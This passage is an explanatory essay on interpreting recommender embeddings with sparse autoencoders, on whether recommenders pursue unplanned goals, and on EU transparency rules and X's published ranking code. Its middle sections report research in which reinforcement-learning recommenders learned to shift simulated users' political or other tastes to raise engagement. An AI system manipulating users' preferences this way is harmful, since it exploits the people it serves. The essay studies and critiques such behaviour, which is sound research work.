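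Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, and Alfasi and colleagues, whose fashion recommender appeared earlier, use other variants. The four studies differ a lot in scale:

| Study | Recommenders | Data | Embedding length | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | BPRMF, LightGCN, SASRec, TiMiRec | Groceries, films, music, local businesses | 64 | 1,024 |
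| Klenitskiy and colleagues | GPTRec, BERT4Rec | Films, music | 64 | 2,048 |
| Arviv and colleagues | Matrix factorisation, NCF | Films; music | 20; 100 | 22; 70 |
| Alfasi and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Fashion | 20 | 50 |

All these recommenders learned only from records of who chose what. Some of the autoencoders are only loosely "sparse". Klenitskiy and colleagues chose a setting for GPTRec on films in which an average of 102 units were active at once to describe 64 numbers. The music autoencoder of Arviv and colleagues has fewer units than the embedding has numbers.

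### From a unit to a name

To name a unit in its analysis of SASRec, a sequence model, RecSAE records the unit's activity for each user and the item that SASRec ranks first. For unit 193 in the grocery data, the items that go with high activity include gluten-free brownie, cookie and pancake mixes.

The software takes the ten cases in which the unit is most active and gives five of them, chosen at random, to a small language model, Llama 3. From the titles, Llama 3 proposed that the unit stands for gluten-free baked goods, particularly mixes. To test a name, Llama 3 then predicts the unit's activity in the remaining five cases and in five where the unit is inactive. The name's score is the share of these ten predictions that fall on the correct side of a threshold, and a name passes if it scores at least 0.8.

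Depending on the recommender and the data, between 63 and 227 distinct names passed, equivalent to 6–22% of the 1,024 units and 13% on average. Wang and colleagues count names rather than units, so the true share of nameable units could be higher if several units had the same name. Flipping a coin for each case would pass 5.5% of units, or 56, so the lowest counts are close to what guessing would produce. The same procedure passed an average of 8% of the recommenders' original 64 dimensions. The autoencoder's units are therefore somewhat easier to name, but most of the increase in the number of names comes from having 16 times as many units as original dimensions.

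Three experts also rated 100 names for relevance and gave them an average of 3.89 out of 4. But they rated only names that had already passed, so their scores don't measure how relevant the other names were.

A unit's name can pass the test and still be wrong. In the data on local businesses, the language model described unit 84 as Southern-style restaurants and bars serving traditional American comfort food. The three businesses listed for it are a hot chicken restaurant, a Mexican bar and an American restaurant, all in Nashville. People mostly review places near where they live, so the unit may stand for Nashville instead. The test could not easily distinguish these two meanings, because a randomly chosen inactive case is likely to be neither in Nashville nor Southern. Better test cases would be Southern restaurants in other cities and sushi bars in Nashville.

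Arviv and colleagues had GPT-4.5 name units from their top items, then measured purity, the share of a unit's top items that carry the matching label in the data set. With matrix factorisation, the comedy, horror and science fiction units had a purity of 100% across their top 50 films, while the crime unit had 52%. If every name belongs to a different unit, they report results for 16 of the 22 film units but only 10 of the 70 music units. They don't report how many of the others GPT-4.5 failed to name.

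A unit's purity for a genre means little unless we know how common that genre is in the data. The drama unit in NCF, a neural recommender, had a purity of 65%, but dramas made up 47% of the viewing records in the larger film data set that Klenitskiy and colleagues used.

Klenitskiy and colleagues instead started from each genre and looked for the unit whose activity correlated best with it, so they don't report what share of units could be named. For GPTRec on films, the best units had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best of the layer's original 64 dimensions.

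Searching 2,048 units also gives more chances of a match than searching 64 dimensions. Linear probes that the researchers trained on the genre labels reached an average correlation of 0.7. If the layer's activity varies equally in all directions, a direction at an angle θ to the probe's has a correlation of 0.7 × cos θ. By a rough calculation, the closest of 64 random directions would typically reach about 0.20, and the closest of 2,048 about 0.29. The extra chances could explain a good part of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

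### Known genres and less obvious concepts

None of these recommenders received genres as inputs, so even a comedy unit represents something the designers never supplied, although it matches a label already in the catalogue. Popularity can be counted from the training data, and Arviv and colleagues found a popularity unit in each of their models. In the matrix factorisation model for films, the unit's top ten films ranked on average in the most popular 4.4%, compared with the top 1.0% in NCF.

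Other units combine known labels or cut across them. Klenitskiy and colleagues found one that responds to Japanese anime but hardly at all to animation in other languages. Others respond to films that aren't in English, films from the 1980s, or films from around 2004–2005, apparently regardless of genre. One unit responds to the Star Wars series, and others each respond almost entirely to a single episode, much as video E had its own unit in the small example.

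Units matched common actors and directors even better than they matched genres, with average correlations of 0.51 for actors and 0.52 for directors. The model may still not represent individual people, because films in a series often share a cast and director, and a unit for the series would match their names too.

The recommender's inputs did not include these concepts, but researchers recognised them all from titles or other item data. Another unit might respond to films that parents watch while settling a baby, or to songs popular with supporters of one party. If the titles have nothing in common, a language model will find no name for the unit or name it after an accidental similarity. An auditor looking for a unit for political leaning would still need independent labels for users, as with a probe.

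The instructions for naming units can also hide failures. Alfasi and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to answer "No clear concept" only if it found no stable broad theme. Units 0–21 mostly got broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which would fit almost any item in a fashion shop. Only the last 14 of the 50 units had clearly specialised names. The researchers didn't test any of the names on held-out items.

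Unit 3, labelled "women's clothing", shows another mismatch. Its top items have similar categories, but their embeddings in the recommender are far apart. The label describes what the items have in common in the catalogue, which isn't necessarily what made the unit respond to them.

### What the rebuilt embeddings lose

To measure how much information the units miss, researchers put the rebuilt embeddings into the recommender and test its accuracy. With RecSAE, NDCG fell by 0–24%, and by 21–24% for all four recommenders on the music data. Wang and colleagues describe performance as largely stable, which understates the losses on the music data. They point out that users are unaffected if engineers only inspect the units and leave the deployed model alone. But a large loss means that the recommender uses information that the units don't represent, so the list of concepts is incomplete.

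Using more active units reduces the drop in ranking quality but makes each embedding harder to read. For GPTRec on films, NDCG fell from 0.100 to 0.098 with an average of 102 active units, 0.095 with 29 and 0.087 with 9.

The ordinary rebuilding error treats all directions alike, although some matter more to the ranking. In a dot-product model, an error in a user's embedding does no harm along a direction where all items have the same position, but an equally large error elsewhere could reverse the order of two films. Arviv and colleagues therefore add a term that compares predictions:

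loss = α‖e − ẽ‖² + β × average of (ŷ − ỹ)² + sparsity penalties

Here e is an original embedding and ẽ is the rebuilt one. The recommender predicts ŷ from the original user and item embeddings and ỹ from the rebuilt ones. Training backpropagates the prediction error through the recommender's scoring function to the autoencoder but leaves the recommender's weights unchanged.

When β was zero, the rebuilt recommendations matched the originals poorly. Increasing β improved the match, but at high values more units became active and they were harder to interpret. The units' top items were most coherent at intermediate values. The paper measures agreement between the original and rebuilt top-30 lists but doesn't report how much accuracy the rebuilt embeddings lost.

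Alfasi and colleagues compared a nested autoencoder with an ordinary one. In the nested version, the first five units have to rebuild the embedding on their own, then the first ten, and so on up to 50. The nested version had an AUC of 0.775 and the ordinary one 0.769, but without a figure for the unmodified recommender, we can't tell how much either lost.

How well an autoencoder rebuilds a recommender's embeddings can depend more on the type of recommender than on the number of units. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) trained 288 autoencoders on two recommenders, ELSA and MultVAE. On films, with 32 active units, the rebuilt embeddings kept 94% of ELSA's NDCG, or 97% when training compared the angles between vectors instead of their distances. MultVAE was harder to rebuild, and comparing angles made its recommendations much worse because its predictions also depend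 on distances.

Spišák and colleagues say their results correct RecSAE's "over-optimistic conclusions" about adding sparse autoencoders to any recommender. They say RecSAE was tested only on SASRec. The revised RecSAE paper covers four recommenders, which answers part of the criticism, but none is a variational autoencoder like MultVAE.

### Turning units up and down

Once a unit has a name, researchers can change its activity, rebuild the embedding and let the recommender finish its work. This is called steering. Wang and colleagues multiplied each unit's activity by −10 or 10 in SASRec. They looked only at cases where the unit was already active and counted how often the top ten contained an item that matched its name:

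| Data | Activity × −10 | Unchanged | Activity × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 9.3% | 30.1% | 43.2% |
| Films | 3.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% |
| Music | 11.2% | 23.3% | 32.3% |

The frequency of other concepts changed by no more than half a percentage point, so steering was fairly specific.

Klenitskiy and colleagues set the activities of units to fixed values. For one user who was mostly recommended action films and thrillers, setting the science fiction unit to 2 added several science fiction films to the list, and setting it to 5 filled the list with them. Many of these were also action films or thrillers, so the list still partly reflected the user's tastes. Across users, values between −2 and 2 mostly reduced accuracy and catalogue coverage by less than 10%, but beyond 5 the losses could be large.

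Steering a unit can show that it has been mislabelled. In BERT4Rec, the autoencoder unit that correlated best with Westerns had a correlation of only 0.16. Turning it up hardly affected the share of Westerns recommended but greatly increased the share of war films. The researchers concluded that the unit stood for war and that the autoencoder had no meaningful unit for Westerns.

Spišák and colleagues matched units to tags that users had given films, then added activity for the chosen unit to each user's profile. In ELSA, this steered recommendations best when they chose the unit that most strongly represented a tag. For one fan of classic Hollywood, turning up the "love story" unit added *Titanic* to the recommendations and also promoted *Casablanca*. In MultVAE, the same rule often chose one unit for many tags, so it couldn't steer towards any particular one. Choosing the unit most specific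 to each tag worked better, though still not as well as steering in ELSA.

Items can be steered too. Arviv and colleagues increased one unit in Bob Dylan's embedding, and he rose into the top 30 for people who mostly listened to metal, contemporary pop and electronic music. These listeners had shown no interest in him before, and the experiment didn't measure whether they would have played his songs. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) uses steering to control popularity bias.

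A successful steering experiment doesn't show that the recommender normally uses the unit. Raising a unit by c adds c × d to the user's embedding, where d is the unit's direction, and changes each item's score by c × (d · q_i), where q_i is the item's embedding. Any direction that lines up with the embeddings of science fiction films raises their scores this way, even one an engineer makes by averaging those embeddings. Klenitskiy and colleagues found that directions from their probes steered GPTRec about as well as the autoencoder's units did. The units were better for Westerns and worse for children's films.

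Negative settings are also hard to interpret, because a unit's activity is never negative in normal use. Multiplying it by −10 pushes the embedding far past the point where the unit is off, so setting it to zero is a better test of normal use. For one user whose list was all science fiction, setting the unit to zero removed some of the films, and setting it to −2 removed them all. An even stronger test would subtract only that unit's contribution from the original embedding, so that rebuilding errors couldn't affect the result, and would do the same for random units with similar activity.

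Alfasi and colleagues changed the six women's clothing units, with little effect on the overall share of women's items. Turning the units down made bras, lingerie and flats less common and jeans more common, so the researchers concluded that the units encode preferences for particular kinds of clothing, not simply gender. They trained the autoencoder on item embeddings but describe changing user representations. If they used the item autoencoder for users, that mismatch may partly explain the small effect.

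### Repeated runs and untrained recommenders

When comparing settings, Klenitskiy and colleagues averaged five training runs for each one because the average correlation with genres fluctuated. The units could differ between runs even if that average stayed the same. For example, one run might produce a single Star Wars unit and another only separate units for each episode. Arviv and colleagues found action and adventure units in matrix factorisation but not in NCF, and a unit for 1980s comedies only in NCF. This could be a real difference between the recommenders or chance variation between two runs. To find out, they could train each autoencoder several times and check how many units reappear with nearly the same direction.

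The four studies in the first table also don't compare their results with an untrained recommender's. In matrix factorisation, untrained embeddings are random, so a unit's top items should have nothing in common. If a language model still gave many of those units names that passed the naming test, the test would be too lenient.

Even before training, a sequence model such as SASRec combines the embeddings of the items in a user's history, so two people with similar histories get similar vectors. Some units in the untrained model might therefore fit a name such as "horror", because horror fans watch many of the same films. Names would be evidence of what the recommender learned only if they passed the test more often after training than before.

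## Whether an unplanned representation amounts to an unplanned goal

A recommender whose embeddings encode gender or politics contains something its designers did not plan. Some people worry that such a system might also pursue something they did not plan, such as making users more extreme because extreme users click more. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training selects models that predict engagement well.
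2. The resulting model may represent users in ways its designers didn't plan.
3. Such a model may favour recommendations that change users.
4. It may therefore pursue a goal that nobody chose.

The evidence on embeddings supports the claim that recommenders learn unplanned representations. The other claims depend on how the company trains the model and on what counts as pursuing a goal.

### Predicting clicks and causing them

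Training on clicks rewards accurate predictions, not clicks. If a user has a 5% chance of clicking on a video, the model does best by predicting 5%, and it gains nothing if the chance rises. Accuracy and engagement can even pull in opposite directions. A model that always predicts the true click probability p still has an average cross-entropy error of

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The lowest expected log loss a model can achieve is 0.50 when the probability of a click is 20% and 0.20 when it is 5%. The model would therefore score better if its users lost interest, because it is easier to predict whether they will click when clicks are rare.

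Ordinary training also ignores the model's influence on users. Once a model is live, a small change to its learned weights affects its average error in two ways:

total change = effect of new predictions on the same data + effect of the change in the data

Engineers train the recommender on a fixed log of past recommendations, so each update depends only on how changing the weights changes the predictions for that log. It does not depend on whether the change would make users more predictable in the future.

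A ranker that shows someone political videos because that person clicks on them may still deepen their interest in politics. But training on the same log would have produced the same weights even if the videos had no such effect. The ranker therefore does not favour the videos because they change the user, and only favouring them for that reason would suggest a goal.

### Why a scoring model need not search for anything

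In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues distinguish systems that training has optimised for something from systems that optimise for something themselves. An optimiser searches through possibilities for ones that do well on some objective. The learning algorithm, which searches for good parameters, is the base optimiser. A trained network that runs its own optimisation algorithm is a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

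A ranker that only scores items doesn't have to be a mesa-optimiser. In the model with six users and five videos, the second coordinate recorded each user's group. That coordinate is an unplanned representation, but the dot product that uses it doesn't compare alternatives or contain an objective. A deep ranker does far more arithmetic, but it usually just passes its inputs through a fixed series of layers.

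The whole system searches, because it sorts the candidates by score, but engineers wrote the sort and the trained network only supplies the predictions. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a post based on the same paper, describes a similar arrangement where people program the search and the network provides only the objective. It suggests that this might make it less useful for the network to learn to search.

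An unplanned representation can still affect which posts the system selects. If predicted clicks depend on political leaning, the system will pick posts that match the user's politics, although nobody made that a criterion. This is as close as a scoring model comes to an unplanned goal. But the system picks those posts because it predicts the user will click on them now, and it doesn't compare how different posts would affect the user later.

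The same post gives a rough model of when training would favour learned search. Suppose training supplies P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of possible policies, and the network faces N situations that each need a completely different policy. Learning to search uses up f of those bits but supplies x bits in every situation, so each situation gets

(P − f) / N + x

compared with P / N without search. Let P be 1,000, f be 400 and x be 10. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without search and 70 with it. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without search and 16 with it, so search becomes worthwhile.

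The formula assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, but recommenders work because people with similar histories tend to like similar things. Having millions of users therefore doesn't necessarily put a recommender in the second position. Companies also use far more computation on training than on any single request, which favours ready-made rules over search.

However, a recommender might still develop an unplanned goal. Predicting people may require a model of how they pursue goals, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network could reuse that model to pursue goals itself. Recommenders that reason in several steps before ranking also have more opportunity to search through possible options. These arguments are theoretical, and in 2019 the researchers expected mesa-optimisers mainly in more advanced systems. They also warned that it would be hard to tell whether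 a given network is one, since "optimiser" has no precise general definition. The sparse autoencoder studies don't show whether recommenders are mesa-optimisers, because they looked for concepts such as genres, not for a search process.

A recommender can work against its users without a hidden objective. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates software that each day picks the one video out of 1,000 that the user is most likely to finish. In the simulation, that likelihood depends equally on how well the video suits the user's preferences and how well it exploits weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers.

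With full information about both, the software got users to finish about 77% of the videos, compared with 46% for software that picked the video users would most enjoy. But it gave users an average value of −2.4, compared with about +3 for the other software, on a scale where 0 stands for doing something else. Software that started with no information and learned from what users finished moved towards the results of the software with full information. It never planned beyond the current video, and people had chosen its objective. The harm follows largely from the assumption that exploiting weaknesses makes people watch more without adding to their enjoyment.

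### A feature that predicts clicks because the model used it

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. In a recommender, these changes create a feedback loop, because recommendations shape the clicks that train the next model.

Suppose a site shows two videos per page, one with a red thumbnail and one without. Viewers click on the top video 12% of the time and the bottom one 6% of the time, whatever the thumbnails look like. At first the site orders the videos at random, so both kinds have a true click rate of 9%. In a small log, however, red thumbnails happen to do slightly better. The site trains a ranker on that log, uses it for 10,000 pages, and then trains a new ranker on the results:

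| | Red thumbnail | Other thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks in the first log | 10 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| First model's prediction | 10% | 8% |
| Resulting position | Top | Bottom |
| Clicks in the second log | 1,200 of 10,000 | 600 of 10,000 |
| Second model's prediction | 12% | 6% |

Thumbnail colour was useless at the start. On new pages in random order, shuffling it would not have reduced the first model's accuracy on average. The second model relies on it heavily, and a test on held-out data from the second log would confirm that colour predicts clicks, but only because the first model used it. Adding display position as an input wouldn't reliably fix the problem, because red thumbnails were always at the top and the two effects can't be separated using the log. Going back to a random order would show that red thumbnails and the others are still clicked 9% of the time.

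If repeated exposure also made viewers like red thumbnails more, a difference would remain even in random order, because the loop would have changed the viewers as well as the log. Training did not reward the first model for its effect on the second log in either case, so the loop can arise without the model having a goal.

### When the training set-up rewards influence

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner wouldn't learn to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and training. They worry that a seemingly harmless change to the training set-up can reveal the incentive.

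In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices:

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward immediately, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. The agents were set to count only the immediate reward, so they should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

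The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that has been cooperating has a higher reward when the learners are compared, so its copies can spread. Large populations often learned to cooperate.

Even without this outer loop, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. It usually repeated its previous action, so cooperating tended to coincide with the higher rewards that earlier cooperation had produced. Setting a learner to ignore future rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if the future didn't matter.

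They also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article came back more often. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Among learners with less than 60% accuracy, it caused less change, so only fairly accurate learners seem to have benefited from influencing users. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment largely solved the problem in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news recommender.

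The recommender was a one-layer network, and the researchers built the changes in users into the simulation. Companies' A/B tests may still work somewhat like the simulation's outer loop. A test that runs for months can favour a version of the ranker because that version has changed its users in ways that raise engagement, even though the training of each version ignored such changes. This is an extrapolation, and the selection pressure is probably weak, because a company compares only a few versions at a time.

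### Rewards over long horizons

Reinforcement learning can make influence on users part of the training objective. A policy chooses recommendations, and training increases

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, such as a click, and the later terms are future rewards. Engineers set γ between 0 and 1. At 0, only the immediate reward counts, and near 1, later rewards count almost as much.

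Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click and leaves the user unchanged, while video B has a 4% chance but raises the user's chance of clicking on each of the next ten videos from 10% to 12%. With γ at 0, only the immediate click counts, so the policy should choose A. With γ at 1, the expected total is 0.10 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.10 clicks for A and 0.04 + 10 × 0.12 = 1.24 for B, so the policy should choose B. The calculation is the same whether B introduced the user to a rewarding hobby or made the user angrier about politics.

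*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering in terms of a recommender's influence on users' interests. Tampering is learnable if the recommender can affect those interests and doing so would increase its expected reward. A policy exploits tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned from the same training if recommendations had no effect on later interests. This second definition seems too broad, because a recommender that optimizes only for the next click could meet it simply by adapting to users whose interests earlier recommendations had changed.

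They tested the idea on five simulated users, each of whom received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and 10% for each of the others. Showing partisan users an article from the opposing side raised their chance of clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75%.

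Q-learning found a similar strategy for all four partisan users. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks, and in the second half it mostly showed articles from the user's own side. It didn't do this with the centrist, whose interests it couldn't usefully change.

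The timing makes sense. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks. With 20 recommendations left, doing so still increases the expected total if it raises the later click rate by more than 1.5 percentage points, but with five left it has to raise the rate by more than 6.

A simple rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the most successful source, earned rewards similar to the trained policy's. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly settled on the manipulative policy when a less manipulative one would have done about as well. The result also means manipulation brought little extra engagement in this simulation. They acknowledge that their model of polarisation is highly simplified, and they didn't test the deep networks that large platforms would use.

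The learned strategy doesn't require a mesa-optimiser. Basic Q-learning stores an estimated value for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest value. According to Hubinger and colleagues, a model that learns each answer separately like this can never be a mesa-optimiser. Training searched for the strategy, and the resulting policy carried out a sequence that had led to clicks before. People had also chosen clicks as the objective, though not polarisation as a means to it.

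In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared short-horizon and long-horizon training. Their simulated users chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, so moving users towards those tastes could raise engagement. The researchers scored the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

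| Tastes used for scoring | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| With random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but with items that users would on average have disliked if their tastes hadn't shifted. The short-horizon one also shifted tastes, though less. The penalty in the last column favored choices that also scored well by the other two sets of tastes. The paper calls the resulting loss of engagement slight, but engagement fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below what the short-horizon recommender achieved.

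Carroll and colleagues say they deliberately chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive to change users, and that not all real settings will be like this. The experiment therefore shows that long-horizon training can find such an incentive where one exists, but it doesn't measure how often real users provide one.

### The exchange over Vendrov and Nixon's essay

Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that making recommenders serve users' values better would also help with aligning advanced AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, objected on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that the core feature of AI alignment is a system that "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in new situations, and that recommenders don't do this. He also found the essay's evidence of harm unconvincing, though he wasn't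 convinced there was no problem.

Ivan Vendrov called the point about deliberate action the real crux. He replied that recommenders trained with reinforcement learning, "a small, but increasing fraction", can carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. He added that these systems regularly face new situations because platforms keep changing. A commenter in the thread questioned this, saying that most reinforcement learning seems better described as repeating what worked in the past, with possible exceptions among the largest projects, such as the game-playing system AlphaZero.

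The simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans gives each side some support. Its policy repeated what had worked in training, but it also used that strategy on simulated users it hadn't been trained on. Shah's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that recommenders form goals and plan how to achieve them, but a recommender can learn to manipulate people without doing either.

Vendrov conceded that the evidence for specific harms was "quite weak and speculative". A note added to the essay in October 2021 says this beside the claims that recommenders cause addiction, damage relationships, reduce cognitive capacity and radicalise people. It also says that the main argument doesn't strongly depend on those claims.

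### Evidence from real platforms

Large platforms have used reinforcement learning. Carroll and colleagues mention work by YouTube and Meta, and a forum discussion, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, cites a Facebook experiment that used it to adjust notifications. According to the discussion, the system would have an incentive to change users' preferences only if its inputs were causally connected to those preferences, and it is unclear from the published account whether a method that considered only immediate rewards would have been enough.

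The field experiment on X by Widmer and colleagues provides more direct evidence that a deployed feed can change people's political opinions. A ranker that optimizes only for immediate engagement could have had that effect as a by-product, so the experiment doesn't show that training favoured posts because they changed opinions. A platform could test this by training a short-horizon and a long-horizon version on the same data, assigning users to them at random, and surveying their opinions before and after. If training did favour posts for that reason, the long-horizon version would shift opinions further, and in a direction that raises later engagement.

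## What feature lists, source code and tests can tell an overseer

A platform can run experiments like these on its own ranker, but regulators, researchers and users need its help to do so. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives them some rights to information about how recommenders work.

### What EU law requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to describe the "main parameters" of their recommenders in plain language in their terms and conditions. The description must cover at least "the criteria which are most significant in determining the information suggested" and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters" (Prighter, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). "Parameters" here means criteria such as watch history or location, not the learned weights inside a model. Platforms don't have to describe every parameter, according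 to *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) summarises the further duties of very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health or minors. The act lists recommender design as a factor in those risks. The platforms must also offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. Regulators can demand an explanation of a recommender's design and logic, and vetted researchers can request non-public data. An outside auditor checks compliance every year.

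The act doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that would stop vetted researchers from asking for some. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, one author's reading of X's code and of the act, finds no duty to publish code, trained weights or the instructions given to a language model. It adds that a platform must give users a statement of reasons when it reduces the visibility of their posts.

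The European Commission issued its first non-compliance decision under the act on 5 December 2025, against X. It covered verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to public data, so it didn't settle how a platform should explain its ranking. The Commission was still investigating X's recommenders in August 2026, according to Onyx Digital Intelligence, and Bekavac and Mayer report that it has also opened an investigation into the risks of Grok, X's language model. Verfassungsblog (2023) had predicted that the value of Article 27 would depend on how people interpreted it, and the part that is hard to interpret for a trained ranker is "relative importance".

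### Why a list of inputs doesn't show their importance

The video site could truthfully list past click rate, topic match and reports as its inputs, but the list wouldn't show how much influence training gave each one. Any of them could have most of the influence or none. Even a measurement of how much the model relies on each feature holds only for a particular prediction, metric and data set, as Pinterest's experiments showed.

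Reliance also concerns the accuracy of predictions, whereas users see the effect of the final score. For a small change in a feature,

change in final score = Σ (value weight of the action × change in its predicted probability)

So a feature's importance depends on value weights as well as learned ones. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reports that X's published weight on replies was 13.5 under its earlier system and 5 in August 2026. The weight on likes was 0.5 both times. Suppose a good topic match raises the chance of a like by 4 percentage points, and an author's high past reply rate raises the chance of a reply by 0.2 points:

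| Weight on replies | Effect of topic match on the score | Effect of past reply rate on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5 | 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 | 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 | 5 × 0.002 = 0.01 |

The edit reverses which feature matters more, although the inputs and the trained model are the same as before.

Article 27 also requires platforms to give reasons. X's staff can give reasons for a value weight, but the only accurate reason for a learned weight may be that it reduced the error on past data. A ranking of features in the terms and conditions would also go out of date, as the drift in Meta's importance rankings suggests.

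Naming a model's most significant input isn't very informative when the model receives little besides a user's history. Asked for the most significant criterion for its feed, X could truthfully answer that it is what the user has engaged with before. That wouldn't help anyone find out whether the model had learned, say, to show a user more posts from one side of politics.

### What X has published since 2023

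In March 2023, Twitter published much of the code behind its feed. In *X just open sourced its algorithm*, helloai recalls hundreds of hand-engineered features spread over many services. The release also revealed some value weights. According to Bekavac and Mayer, a reply weighed as much as 27 likes, or 150 if the original poster responded to it. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, equates a reply with 27 retweets. This seems to be a slip, because it also gives a like half the weight of a retweet, which makes 27 likes equal to 13.5 retweets.

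According to the same article, key parameters, feature sets, trained weights and data were missing. So outsiders could see that predicted replies counted heavily, but not what made the model predict a reply. In a large 2025 update, X added Grok to the system's moderation, annotation and ranking.

X published a new repository in January 2026 and claims in its README to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". Unlike the 2023 release, the repository omits the value weights, which X withheld "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. X also gave no information about the training data.

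The May 2026 update added a small trained model with two layers and code for classifying posts and placing advertisements. X described the model's part of the release as runnable, but the surrounding system couldn't be run. Roberg, in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the Rust code had no build file and that values were missing for more than sixty named settings, including the weights on likes and reports. Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, found 18 references to a shared module that X hadn't released.

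X published the value weights in August 2026, in a release that Kumari describes as 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X reported that outside researchers had trained and run the scoring model before the release. This is evidence that the code works, but it doesn't show what X's own model has learned, because training the same code on different data produces different weights. Onyx Digital Intelligence points out that X describes its production model in the documentation as larger than the released one but doesn't specify by how much.

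X's vice president of product said of that release that anyone could now run the systems that filter out rule-breaking posts, but Kumari reports that X kept back the systems that use Grok to predict violations. Onyx Digital Intelligence's reading suggests both could be roughly true, because the code for handling spam labels and some of the code that assigns them are public, but the instructions to the language model are missing. According to a comment in the code, X excluded them to make the system harder to game.

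### What "no hand-engineered features" leaves in place

X's claim about hand-engineered features is narrower than it sounds. The same README lists components that attach engagement counts, language codes and mutual-follow scores to posts. The model that retrieves posts from unfamiliar accounts takes "user features" as well as the user's history. X may mean that its ranking model doesn't receive hand-made descriptions of a post's relevance, though other parts of the system still use such features.

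Aras found a component in the May code that attaches a guess at the viewer's gender, with a confidence score, to a request for the feed. He also found scores for a post's quality and for "slop". The code doesn't show what happens to the gender guess afterwards, so it supports the claim that X's software can guess a viewer's gender, but not that men and women get different feeds because of it.

Many hand-written rules also act on the feed. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes several in the August code:

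- Replies and reposts from accounts the user follows lose 25% of their score, just as posts from strangers do.
- One post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, can move up to around the 15th or 16th place.
- Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow have to pass 26 visibility checks that don't apply to followed accounts.
- The advertising software can reorder posts after ranking so that ads appear only next to suitable ones.

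Onyx Digital Intelligence documents the exemptions in a check for coordinated reply spam, which can set a reply's ranking score to zero. The check skips threads started by anyone with fewer than 1,000 followers, replies by government accounts, and replies by accounts with a high internal reputation score. These exemptions are policies rather than results of training, and reading the code is a good way to discover them.

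### How far one can trace a decision through the code

X's 2025 repository has about 615,000 lines. Bekavac and Mayer began with the finished timeline and traced each decision backwards to the components and data behind it. They skipped code that the live system never calls, then sorted the rest into four tiers:

| Tier | What a reader can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that rescales an account's reputation score |
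| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The discount on posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow |
| Interface only | A request to a hidden service, and what comes back | The component that attaches Grok's annotations |
| Opaque | A name | An internal table of "evergreen" content |

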